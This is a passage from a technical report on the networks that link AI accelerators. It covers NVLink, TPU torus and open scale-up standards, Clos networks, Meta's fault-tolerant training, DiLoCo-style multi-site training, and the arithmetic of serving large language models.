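| 4 | 2022 | H100 | 900 | 8 |
| 5 | 2024 | B200 | 1,800 | 72 |
| 6 | 2026 | Rubin | 3,600 | 72 |

The jump from 8 GPUs to 72 matters at least as much as the extra bandwidth. A 72-GPU rack could hold all 64 GPUs of DeepSeek-V3's expert group, whose traffic had to cross the slower links between servers. A rack also has far more memory than a server. Nvidia lists 20.7 terabytes for the Vera Rubin rack, and if 80 percent of that is usable, the rack could hold two and a half copies of Llama's training state.

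Nvidia's roadmap goes up to 1,152 GPUs in one scale-up network, with optical links. A planned 576-GPU version adds a second layer of switches, which makes some paths longer. In July 2026, Shilov reported rumors that Nvidia's 144-GPU racks would slip from 2027 to 2028 (*Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, 2026). The company's chief executive did not address the rumors.

### Google's torus and Huawei's Unified Bus

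Google connects its TPUs with the Inter-Chip Interconnect, or ICI, which has no packet switches between the chips. In the larger systems, each TPU has links to six neighbors in a three-dimensional grid. Opposite edges of the grid also connect, which makes it a torus. Data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between.

Google can build very large torus networks, such as the 9,216-chip one for the TPU7x (also known as Ironwood), because each chip needs only six links regardless of the network's size. The disadvantage is that data may have to travel many hops, up to 24 in a torus of 16 × 16 × 16 chips, while any two GPUs in Nvidia's rack are one switch apart.

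Google assembled the 4,096-chip torus of its TPU v4 from racks of 64 chips, each a 4 × 4 × 4 cube. Optical fibers leave each face of the cube at 16 positions. Forty-eight optical circuit switches join the fibers of different racks, with one switch for each position in each of the three directions. The switches steer light from one fiber to another without reading the data. An operator can reconfigure them to give each job its own torus or to leave out a broken rack.

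Optical circuit switches are too slow to redirect individual messages. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (Yoshizawa, 2026) puts the switching time at milliseconds and a full reconfiguration at seconds, because the equipment at both ends must restart its connections. Llama's tensor-parallel exchanges take a millisecond or two each, so operators would normally change the wiring only between jobs.

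Huawei's Unified Bus can work as a mesh, a switched network or a mixture. Its best-known system, CloudMatrix384, joins 384 Ascend accelerators across several racks, using optical links and two levels of switches. The large number of accelerators partly makes up for their lower individual speed. According to Xu and colleagues, an Ascend 910C has about a third of the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, but 384 of them have 1.8 times the combined speed of 72 B200s. Whether a model can use all of that speed depends on traffic between the two levels of switches, where congestion is more likely than in a single-level network. Xu and colleagues, some of whom work at Huawei, list Unified Bus's deployment as vendor-reported.

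### The open alternatives

NVLink and ICI each tie the buyer to one company's system. Several groups of companies have published open designs so that accelerators and switches from different suppliers could work together.

UALink allows up to 1,024 accelerators on one level of switches. The limit comes from its 10-bit addresses, which have 1,024 possible values. UALink doesn't allow links between switches, so operators can't add a second level. The UALink Consortium published its first specification in April 2025 and a second version in April 2026, but products are only starting to appear.

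Other designs adapt Ethernet, the standard technology for office and data-center networks. Broadcom's SUE also allows up to 1,024 accelerators. ESUN, from the Open Compute Project (an industry group for shared hardware designs), covers only the lower network layers and leaves the rest to other standards.

One weakness of ordinary Ethernet as a scale-up network is that it spends a lot of its capacity on addresses and other labels. To move 256 bytes of data between two accelerators' memories, the usual method sends 334 bytes, so about 77 percent of the traffic is useful data. SUE reaches at most 92 percent. UALink packs data into fixed units of 640 bytes, so a 256-byte transfer on its own fills only 40 percent of a unit, though several small transfers can share one.

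Ordinary Ethernet can also lose data when a switch is overloaded, and the sender must then resend it across the whole path. In most scale-up designs, including NVLink, the receiver reports how much buffer space it has left, and each link corrects its own errors.

Nvidia says NVLink has a third of the latency of off-the-shelf Ethernet and lets systems generate text up to 2.3 times as fast. Nvidia's comparisons don't cover Ethernet designed for scale-up, and one used a simulated model. There is little independent evidence for or against these claims. The 1,024-chip limits for UALink and SUE are only what the specifications allow, whereas Nvidia's 72 and Google's 9,216 are the sizes of existing machines.

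### Clos networks and oversubscription

A scale-out network connects thousands of servers, usually over InfiniBand or Ethernet. Each server has network adapters that can read the accelerators' memory without going through the main processor. The fastest current adapters carry 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, per second. A Rubin GPU can send 1,800 gigabytes per second over NVLink, 18 times as much as one of these adapters.

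No single switch has enough ports for a whole cluster, so engineers stack switches in levels. The most common arrangement is a Clos network, also called a fat tree. The bottom switches connect to the servers and use half their ports to reach the level above, where the switches do the same. A three-level network of switches with k ports each can connect:

machines = k³ ÷ 4.

With 64 ports per switch this gives 65,536 machines, and with 128 ports, 524,288. The 64-port version needs 5,120 switches.

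In this full version, each level has as much bandwidth going up as coming in from below, so half the machines can send to the other half at full speed. Operators can save money by installing fewer links at the top. If a switch has 64 links down and 23 up, the network is oversubscribed by about 2.8 to 1. Traffic between machines on the same switch is unaffected, but if all 64 machines send data upward at once, each gets a little more than a third of its normal speed.

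SAKURAONE, the 800-GPU cluster, avoids oversubscription. Its operator, Sakura Internet, gave each H100 a 400-gigabit Ethernet adapter and built the network from 24 switches that run open-source software. In 2025 it ranked 49th among the world's supercomputers on a standard test and was the only one in the top 100 with a fully open network. Ethernet and open software can evidently support a training cluster of this size, but frontier clusters have more than a hundred times as many chips.

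### Meta's network for 100,000 GPUs

Meta has built a much larger Ethernet network. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster that spans several nearby buildings. One level of switches connects the GPUs in a rack. A second connects the racks in what Meta calls an AI Zone, and a third connects the zones in a building. The third-level switches in each building also link directly to those in every other building. The network is oversubscribed by 2.8 to 1 between zones and between buildings.

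Latency grows as data passes through more switches:

| Location of the two GPUs | Latency compared with the same rack |
|---|---|
| Same rack | 1 |
| Different racks, same zone | 7 |
| Different zones, same building | 15 |
| Different buildings | 30 |

Meta keeps each copy of the model within one zone or building. Only the data-parallel exchange between copies crosses buildings.

Suppose each chip in Llama's training step has a 50 GB per second link to the scale-out network. When every chip sends data out of its zone at once, oversubscription cuts this to about 18 GB per second. The data-parallel exchange, 13 GB per chip, would take about 0.7 seconds of a 6-second step, and much of that could overlap with computation. The 240 GB of tensor-parallel traffic would take 13 seconds, and the chips would have to wait for nearly all of it.

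The added latency would slow training less. A round of an exchange that took 2 microseconds within a rack would take 60 between buildings. Llama's 512 tensor-parallel exchanges have 14 rounds each in a ring of eight, so they would take 0.4 seconds per step. A single ring all-reduce among 32 copies has 62 rounds and would take less than 4 milliseconds. Latency would slow text generation far more. With 252 exchanges per token and the same 60-microsecond rounds, a user would get fewer than five tokens per second, even with unlimited bandwidth.

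### Where each kind of parallelism goes

Like tensor parallelism, expert parallelism belongs on the fastest network if the group fits. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a common rule that keeps data-parallel groups fairly close together and lets pipeline traffic travel farthest, because a pipeline stage sends modest amounts of data to just one neighbor. Meta does the opposite, keeping pipeline groups closer together and letting data-parallel traffic travel farthest.

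Both choices can make sense. Pipeline transfers follow every microbatch, while gradient exchanges happen once per step. In Meta's large runs, a step takes about 20 seconds, which leaves enough time to overlap a slow exchange with computation. Meta also wants each copy of the model to be able to fail and restart without stopping the others, which is easier if the copies share as little as possible.

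| Parallelism | Usual place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Scale-up network | Hundreds of large exchanges per step, with the chips waiting |
| Expert | Scale-up network if it is large enough, otherwise nearby racks | Every chip may send to every other, often unevenly |
| Pipeline | Scale-out network, within a building at Meta | Small transfers to one neighbor, but many per step |
| Data | Scale-out network, between buildings at Meta | One exchange per step, which can overlap with computation |

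### Clos or torus

McClure and colleagues also compared Clos and torus networks for training. They calculated how long each collective would take instead of measuring it on hardware. They assumed that every link runs at 400 gigabits per second and ignored queues.

The torus is better at an all-gather, in which every chip collects a piece of data from every other chip, because each chip can receive over several links at once. The Clos is better at an all-to-all exchange in all but small groups, because messages in a torus take up links on every chip they pass. For DeepSeek-V3's expert traffic, the calculated time is 35 milliseconds on the Clos and 282 on the torus. Spreading the expert groups over two dimensions of the torus would reduce its time to 184 milliseconds.

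The calculated gap for all-reduce is also large. In a 462-billion-parameter model with 48 copies, combining the gradients takes 1.12 seconds on the Clos and 4.83 seconds on the torus. But McClure and colleagues assume that chips can't split a message into pieces. Large clusters don't have to accept that limit, and ring all-reduce saves traffic by splitting messages. With a 7.2 GB gradient and 50 GB per second links, a ring of 48 would take about 0.3 seconds on either network. The all-to-all result is better evidence against the torus, since those messages have to cross the network whether or not the chips split them.

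The torus is also more sensitive than a Clos to where a job's parts run. Scattering them at random across a three-dimensional torus triples the distances between them, while moving them within a Clos without oversubscription adds at most a few microseconds per message. Placement also matters on Meta's Clos because it is oversubscribed.

Neither a three-dimensional torus nor a three-level Clos is clearly cheaper. Both need about three links per accelerator. The torus needs only small six-port switches, which can sit beside each chip, while the Clos needs fewer but much larger switches.

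### The links that consumer machines lack

A gaming PC has fast connections inside its graphics chip, but no scale-up network and no data-center adapter. Nvidia has left NVLink off its gaming cards since the 2022 generation, so two cards in one PC communicate over PCIe. Nvidia says NVLink 6 has more than 14 times the bandwidth of PCIe Gen6, and home computers mostly have older PCIe versions that run at half or a quarter of Gen6's speed.

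The difference is much larger between machines. A common home network port carries 1 gigabit, or 0.125 gigabytes, per second, which is 1/800 the speed of the fastest data-center adapters. If eight PCs split each of Llama's layers over such ports, each tensor-parallel exchange for an 8,192-token prompt would take 3.8 seconds. The 252 exchanges needed to read the prompt would take 16 minutes, compared with about a quarter of a second over the NVLink connections in a single H100 server.

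## Training through failures and across distant data centers

In Meta's 100,000-GPU network, only the gradient exchange between copies of the model crosses from one building to another. Training is usually synchronous, which means no copy can start its next step until every copy has contributed its gradient to the current one. A fault in any chip therefore stops the entire run, and the links between buildings have to carry a full gradient at every step.

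Both problems grow with the size of the cluster. Limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators beyond a single data center, according to Shilov (2026) in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

### Why one fault stops every chip

When a GPU fails in the middle of a step, the other GPUs in its tensor-parallel group wait for a partial sum that never arrives. The neighboring pipeline stages run out of work, and every other copy of the model stops at the next gradient exchange. The operator can't just drop the failed GPU, because standard communication software fixes the list of participants when it starts. Instead, all GPUs reload the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and optimizer state, and continue from there.

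At moderate scale, failures waste little training time. Salpekar and colleagues describe a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that is one interruption every 2.6 hours. The job still spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on useful training. Hardware faults caused 78 percent of the interruptions, most often in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory.

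Silent errors in the calculations were rarer but harder to trace. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters in a 2-trillion-parameter model jumped to enormous values. Numerical errors caused 37 interruptions in all, which engineers traced to seven servers. Some of the searches took days.

At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of 10 minutes:

useful share of time = (18 − 10) ÷ 18 = 44 percent.

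Recovery takes longer in a bigger cluster. Setting up the connections between 16,000 GPUs takes 17 seconds, but with 98,000 it takes about 200 seconds. Finding a replacement GPU can take another five minutes, unless the operator keeps spares running. The first step after a restart can also take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

The 44 percent depends heavily on the failure rate. At the per-GPU failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 50 minutes instead of every 18, and a 10-minute recovery would leave 80 percent of the time for training.

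### Restarting one copy at a time

Meta's solution is to let each copy of the model fail and recover on its own. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on about 98,000 H100s in four buildings, which held 12 copies of a model with several trillion parameters. Each copy occupied 8,192 GPUs. When one GPU fails, recovery goes as follows:

1. The other copies notice that the gradient exchange hasn't finished within 60 seconds.
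2. They agree on which copies are healthy, form a new exchange group without the broken one, and repeat the step if necessary.
3. Training continues with 11 copies while the system replaces the GPU and restarts the twelfth.
4. The restarted copy fetches the current weights and optimizer state from the healthy copies, which are already working on the next step. At the end of that step it contributes a gradient of zero.

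The zero gradient lets the restarted copy catch up without making the others wait. The copy adds nothing to the sum, but it receives the same sum as the others and applies the same update to the same weights, so it ends the step identical to them.

This requires an all-reduce whose participants can change during a run. Nvidia's standard software runs the control logic for the exchange on the GPUs, which are poorly suited to it. In Meta's version, CPUs keep track of the participants while the GPUs move and add the data. Its speed is close to Nvidia's.

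Repairing a copy still takes 10 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues calculate that the whole cluster stops for only three of them. For the other seven, 11 of the 12 copies keep working:

useful share of time = (8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80 percent.

The 80 percent comes from a single test and is somewhat optimistic. In that test, the failure stopped the cluster for about three minutes, and the copy's return added another 100 seconds. The total delay of roughly 4.7 minutes would give 72 percent. Salpekar and colleagues attribute a minute and a half of the delay to a software bug and a system that smooths out changes in power use. They had fixes for both but had not repeated the test at full scale.

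When copies drop out, each step processes less text, which could harm the model. To check this, Salpekar and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters on 256 GPUs. Even when they removed three copies at once for 4,000 steps, the loss and the scores on outside tests ended up indistinguishable from those of an undisturbed run. They acknowledge that the result may not hold at full scale, but almost no company could afford to run the comparison at that size.

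Meta settled on 10 to 20 copies. With more copies, each failure would take away less capacity, but every copy has to store the full training state.

The method changes which copies of the model take part in the gradient exchange, but the buildings must still exchange a full gradient at every step. This is practical over Meta's dedicated network but not over an ordinary long-distance connection.

### DiLoCo

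Low-communication training lets groups of chips train separately for many steps between exchanges. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google researchers introduced in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe the procedure for several copies of a model, ideally one per data center:

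1. All copies start with the same weights, and each receives its own share of the training text.
2. Each copy trains for H ordinary steps, called inner steps, with its own optimizer, a variant of Adam. The chips within a data center still synchronize at every step.
3. Each copy subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference is its outer gradient.
4. The data centers average their outer gradients with an all-reduce.
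5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, treats this average as if it were an ordinary gradient and uses it to update the shared starting weights.
6. Every copy adopts the updated weights and begins another H steps. It keeps its own inner optimizer's running averages, so the data centers never have to send those.

Suppose a parameter has the value 1.00 at the last exchange, and two copies of the model move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Subtracting this average would give 0.92, the mean of the two copies' values. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, carrying over part of the earlier outer gradients so that repeated movement in one direction builds up. In DiLoCo's experiments, this produced much better models than plain averaging.

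The theory behind DiLoCo is incomplete. Charles and colleagues point out that an outer gradient generally isn't the gradient of any function, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

### How much bandwidth it saves

Take a model with 70 billion parameters that trains at two sites, with 10 seconds per step. In ordinary data parallelism with 16-bit gradients, each site must send:

70 billion × 16 bits = 1,120 gigabits per exchange

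1,120 gigabits ÷ 10 seconds = 112 gigabits per second (Gb/s).

Now suppose the sites exchange outer gradients every 100 steps and round each number to 4 bits:

70 billion × 4 bits = 280 gigabits per exchange

280 gigabits ÷ 1,000 seconds = 0.28 Gb/s.

Exchanging less often cuts the traffic by a factor of 100, and the rounding cuts it by another factor of 4, for a total of 400. With many sites in a ring, each would send nearly twice as much in both cases.

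The 0.28 Gb/s is an average. Plain DiLoCo sends all 280 gigabits at once, and the chips wait until the transfer finishes. Over a 1 Gb/s link, they wait 280 seconds after every 1,000 seconds of training, so they are idle 22 percent of the time.

Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 variant, removes most of this waiting. It divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times. With 100 fragments in the example, the sites would exchange one fragment of 2.8 gigabits at each step. Each fragment would still be exchanged only once every 100 steps, but the link would carry a steady 0.28 Gb/s. The chips also keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps late. Such short delays hardly affect the model's quality, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

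### The cost in quality

Copies that train separately drift apart, which can make the combined model worse. Charles and colleagues measured this effect in models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using 30 inner steps between exchanges. The percentages below show how much DiLoCo's final loss differed from that of ordinary data-parallel training on the same amount of text. A positive number means DiLoCo did worse.

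| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Training with more copies lowers the model's quality, but this effect shrinks as the model grows. Small differences in loss can represent a lot of compute. The data-parallel results for the two largest models suggest that a data-parallel run with about a fifth less compute would have matched the 2.4-billion-parameter model trained with eight copies.

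DiLoCo with a single copy does slightly better than ordinary training at every size, even with no other copy to exchange with, so its outer optimizer evidently helps by itself. A single copy is therefore the better baseline for judging how much the separation hurts. Against that baseline, eight copies do 1.5 percent worse at the largest size in the table, and even two copies do about 0.3 percent worse.

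Charles and colleagues used the trend to predict that DiLoCo with two copies would beat data-parallel training above several billion parameters. The prediction held when they trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. DiLoCo also worked well with larger batches than data-parallel training did. This matters for very large clusters because the limit on useful batch size is one thing that stops developers from adding chips.

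Frontier models are far larger than 10 billion parameters, so using DiLoCo for them relies on the trend continuing. Exchanging less often saves more bandwidth but also gives the copies more time to drift.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

In both DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, one slow or broken site can still hold up the rest. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, avoids this by letting each group of chips, called a learner, keep taking inner steps without waiting for the others. A central program, the syncer, holds the shared weights and runs on ordinary processors.

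After every step, each learner reports its progress to the syncer. When a fragment of the model is due for an exchange, the syncer waits only for a minimum number of learners, called a quorum. It collects the fragment from those that have reported, combines the versions, applies the outer optimizer and sends back the result. A learner that is broken or late misses that round and picks up the shared weights later.

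The syncer gives each learner's contribution a weight:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken).

If a learner loses half its chips but takes as many steps as before, it processes half as many tokens, so its contribution gets a quarter of the weight.

A quorum of one keeps all the chips busy, but the syncer may then combine too few contributions. Google therefore added a grace window. If an exchange may take up to two steps, and the quorum and the data transfer need less time than that, the syncer spends part of the remainder waiting for more learners. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this with eight learners on two kinds of TPU that ran at different speeds, training a model with 2 billion parameters:

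| Syncer's rule | Useful time | Average text score | Average image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all 8 learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for 1 learner | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for 1 learner, plus a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the chips were always busy but the model was much worse.

The same researchers simulated failures in clusters too large to test. They measured goodput, the percentage of the cluster's time spent on useful training steps, and assumed that each chip fails once a year on average. At that rate, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every 3.5 minutes, and a cluster of 1.2 million has one every 26 seconds.

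| Chips | 1 learner, not elastic | 1 learner, elastic | 2 learners | 4 learners | 8 learners | 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| 300,000 | 57% | 80% | 88% | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 80% | 89% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 70% | 82% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 54% | 73% | 80% | 86% |

Training with a single learner is ordinary data-parallel training. "Elastic" means that the run can continue on fewer chips after a failure, although all of them pause while the system reconfigures. As a rule of thumb, several learners together achieve the same goodput as one learner running alone on its share of the chips. For example, eight learners on 1.2 million chips reach 88 percent goodput, the same as one elastic learner on 150,000 chips.

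*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, compares that 88 percent with 27 percent for data-parallel training without elasticity. But Google could already continue training Gemini 2.5 on fewer chips after a local failure, so 58 percent is the fairer comparison.

The assumed failure rate is also high. Meta's figure of one failure every 18 minutes among 100,000 GPUs works out to one per GPU every 3.4 years. At that rate, data-parallel training would lose less time to failures, and separate learners would have a smaller advantage.

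The simulated failures did little harm to real models. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, removing capacity to simulate failures across 1.2 million chips. With eight learners, the model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for elastic data-parallel training under the same failures. The method also matched data-parallel training without failures in a 9-billion-parameter model. The experiments used only thousands of physical chips, so they are better evidence about model quality than about how the software would behave on a million chips.

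Since learners can join and leave freely, an operator can also borrow chips that would otherwise sit idle. In one experiment, a run with four learners temporarily grew to 16 and did half of its total computation with 16. This shortened training by 38 percent, compared with 20 percent for data-parallel training with the same extra chips.

### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

A developer with enough money can keep the same training method and build faster links between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes such a plan for the eastern United States. The plan places data centers near 23 existing gas power plants, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects them with 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. The data centers would use 10 gigawatts in total, about eight times as much as Colossus 2.

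This would power about 3.7 million GPUs, enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations in roughly 100 days, or 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI imagines a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. The sites would use ordinary data parallelism and exchange gradients at every step.

Epoch AI estimates that a batch of 1.1 billion tokens would still be useful in a run of this size. The run then has about 1.8 million steps, and each can take 4.8 seconds. If communication may add at most 5 percent, each exchange has to finish in about 250 milliseconds. Light in optical fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, and Epoch AI assumes links of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second:

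travel time = 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km = 24 milliseconds

transfer time = 72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second = 192 milliseconds.

The total is a little under 220 milliseconds. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Epoch AI puts the cost at only $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fiber and most of the rest for switches. That is less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, and the servers would cost another $150 billion.

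The result depends on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was 63 million tokens. If batches larger than that did not help, the run would need about 17 times as many steps, each lasting less than 0.3 seconds. A 220-millisecond exchange at each step would then make training about 80 percent longer, unless the chips could keep computing during the exchange. Low-communication training would need far less bandwidth. With 4-bit exchanges every 100 steps of 4.8 seconds each, as in the DiLoCo example, the links would need to carry only about 0.6 terabits per second on average.

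Failures could be a bigger problem than bandwidth. At Meta's rate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, 3.7 million GPUs would have one about every 29 seconds. If every failure meant a 10-minute restart of the whole cluster, the run would make almost no progress. The operator would need Meta's or Google's method, or something similar, however fast the links were.

Companies would accept this extra complexity mainly to get enough electricity. Utilities are reluctant to commit several gigawatts to one customer, and requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the US grid take over 55 months. But fiber that crosses state lines needs many permits, each added link can fail, and future training methods may need more communication than current ones. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can, and to spread training over several sites mainly when they need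 more than 10 gigawatts. Every site on its November 2026 list has less than 1.3 gigawatts.

### What companies have done so far

Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several nearby buildings, using data parallelism between them. Microsoft has described a plan to link data centers in different regions for training. Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart and compared the run with one on 3,072 GPUs at a single site. Nvidia's software split the data the two sites exchanged into chunks and sent them while the chips were computing.

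Google tested Decoupled DiLoCo by training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. Douillard says this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. That speedup is plausible, because the model's 16-bit gradients total 192 gigabits and would take at least 38 seconds to send at 5 Gb/s. Chips that had to wait for that transfer at every step would be idle most of the time.

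The cloud company WhiteFiber has connected two H200 clusters 52 miles apart at 111.2 terabits per second, according to the trade publication StorageReview. Llama 3.1 405B's gradients would take about 60 milliseconds to cross that link, compared with more than 20 minutes at 5 gigabits per second. DriveNets, which supplied the network, describes it as the first commercial AI cluster of its kind.

Clusters on different continents could also train a model together. Light in fiber would take at least 72 milliseconds to travel between two clusters 9,000 miles (14,500 kilometers) apart, which is no obstacle if exchanges are rare. Bandwidth would be the tighter limit. Sending the 16-bit gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model over a 25 Gb/s link would take 45 seconds, so the run would need a smaller model, compression or infrequent exchanges.

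Of the training runs companies have described, only Gemini 2.5's produced a frontier model, and it used buildings that were close together. Nvidia's run shows that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters can be trained across data centers that are far apart. Google's run over slow links is evidence that low-communication training works, but weaker evidence that it works at frontier scale.

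### What has to stay inside each site

All of these methods keep at least one complete copy of the model at each site and send only gradients or weights between sites. They can delay an exchange because a copy can keep training with slightly outdated weights, whereas chips that share a layer cannot delay their exchanges.

Distance alone rules out tensor parallelism between cities. In the Llama example, each training step includes 512 tensor-parallel exchanges with 14 rounds each. If some of the eight chips were 1,000 kilometers away from the others, every round would take at least 5 milliseconds:

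512 × 14 × 5 milliseconds = 36 seconds of waiting per step.

The step itself takes about 6 seconds. Faster links wouldn't help, because the delay is the time light takes to travel the distance. Expert parallelism has the same problem.

Pipeline parallelism could cross long distances more easily. But if half of Llama's 16 stages were in another city, the roughly 128 copies of the model on Meta's cluster would together send about 550 GB in each direction per step, about two thirds the size of the model's 810 GB of gradients. DiLoCo can't make these transfers less frequent, because a stage can't start until its input arrives.

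Therefore, only the chips that hold a single copy of the model need to be closely connected, not the whole cluster. In Meta's layout for Llama, a copy took 128 H100s. In Meta's failure test, a copy of a model with several trillion parameters took 8,192. Training is still synchronous within each copy, so one broken chip stops all the others in that copy.

Generating text for training needs even less communication. Developers now use much of their compute for this, producing either synthetic data or attempts at tasks, which they then score. A site doing this work needs a recent copy of the weights and sends back text, which is far smaller. It must be able to run the model but doesn't need memory for gradients or optimizer state.

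## Serving a frontier model to many users

Answering users' prompts, like generating text for training, takes only forward passes. These come in two phases that need different things from the hardware.

### Prefill and decode

In prefill, the chips run all the tokens of a prompt through the model at once. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it, and each requires a full pass through the model.

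The key-value cache connects the two phases. For every token, it holds lists of numbers called keys and values, which attention computes in each layer. Prefill fills the cache for the prompt. Each decode step then reads the conversation's whole cache and adds an entry for the new token. Llama 3.1 405B stores eight keys and eight values per layer, with 128 numbers in each:

126 layers × 16 lists × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 516 kilobytes per token.

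A conversation of 8,192 tokens therefore takes up 4.2 GB.

Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that prefill resembles training. The chips use each weight they read for many tokens, so arithmetic is often the limit. For Llama, an 8,192-token prompt takes about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, which 16 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed would finish in about a second. In decode, the chips must read the weights again for every token, so memory bandwidth is usually the limit.

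### The speed limit for one user

The highest possible decode speed for a single user follows from how fast the chips can read the weights:

tokens per second = combined memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights read per token.

Only chips that read at the same time add to the combined bandwidth. Xu and colleagues calculate that Llama's 810 GB of 16-bit weights need at least 13 H100s, with 64 GB usable on each. Those 13 would have room left for the caches of only about five conversations of 8,192 tokens. Meta uses 16 chips, in two servers of eight.

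An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Meta's two servers form a pipeline, and a single user's token is only ever in one of them, so only eight of the 16 chips are reading for that user at any moment. This limits the user to 33 tokens per second, half of what would be possible if all 16 chips read at once. At 33 tokens per second, writing 8,192 tokens takes more than four minutes, while reading a prompt of that length takes about a second.

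Splitting a layer over eight chips helps only if the chips can combine their results quickly. The target of 10 to 25 milliseconds per token left 4 to 10 microseconds for each of Llama's 252 exchanges. One token's list of numbers is 33 kilobytes, which a 450 GB per second link sends in less than a tenth of a microsecond. Nearly all of the exchange time goes to fixed delays, such as starting the exchange, passing through switches and waiting for the slowest chip.

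Software can get around the limit by producing several tokens per pass. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass, which reads the weights only once. Some models have extra output layers that predict these tokens, a method called multi-token prediction.

### Batching

Operators serve many users together in a batch. The chips read the weights once per step for the whole batch, but they have to read every conversation's cache separately:

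time per step = (weights + users × cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth.

Sixteen H100s have 1,024 GB of usable memory. Llama's weights leave 214 GB, enough for 50 conversations of 8,192 tokens. The operator can divide the users into two groups of 25, so that each server works on one group while the other server works on the other. Per step, a server reads 405 GB of weights and 53 GB of cache, which takes 17 milliseconds:

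| | 1 user | 50 users |
|---|---|---|
| Time per token for each user | 30 ms | 34 ms |
| Tokens per second for each user | 33 | 29 |
| Tokens per second in total | 33 | 1,460 |

The same chips produce 44 times as much text, while each user's speed falls by only about a tenth. These figures are upper limits because they leave out exchanges and other delays.

Here the cache limits the batch. Arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights only at about 295 users per group:

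989 trillion operations per second ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second = 295.

With conversations of only 500 tokens, about 830 would fit in memory, and arithmetic would become the limit.

### A mixture-of-experts model

DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model from 2025, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. In most layers, a router picks eight of 256 experts. At 8 bits per parameter, the whole model takes up 671 GB, but a single user's token needs only 37 GB of it. Eight B200s, each with a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, could read that much in 0.6 milliseconds:

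64,000 GB per second ÷ 37 GB = about 1,700 tokens per second.

Exchanges between the chips would lower this limit. If each of the 61 layers needs two exchanges of 10 microseconds each, they would add 1.2 milliseconds per token and cut the speed to about 560 tokens per second.

The operator can't save memory by loading only the experts a token needs, because the router picks experts layer by layer as the token passes through the model. Of the 37 GB of weights each token uses, about 20 GB are expert weights. Fetching those from another machine over a 50 GB per second link would take 0.4 seconds per token, several hundred times as long as reading all 37 GB from the chips' own memory.

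With many users, the chips need nearly all the experts at every step anyway. If the router picked experts at random, the share in use would be:

share of experts = 1 − (31/32)^(tokens in the batch).

R1's two parameter counts imply that about 16.5 billion parameters serve every token and 654.5 billion belong to the experts. This gives the amount of data the chips must read:

| Tokens in the batch | Share of experts in use | Weights read per step | Weights read per token |
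|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 37 GB | 37 GB |
| 4 | 12% | 95 GB | 24 GB |
| 16 | 40% | 277 GB | 17 GB |
| 32 | 64% | 434 GB | 14 GB |
| 128 | 98% | 660 GB | 5 GB |
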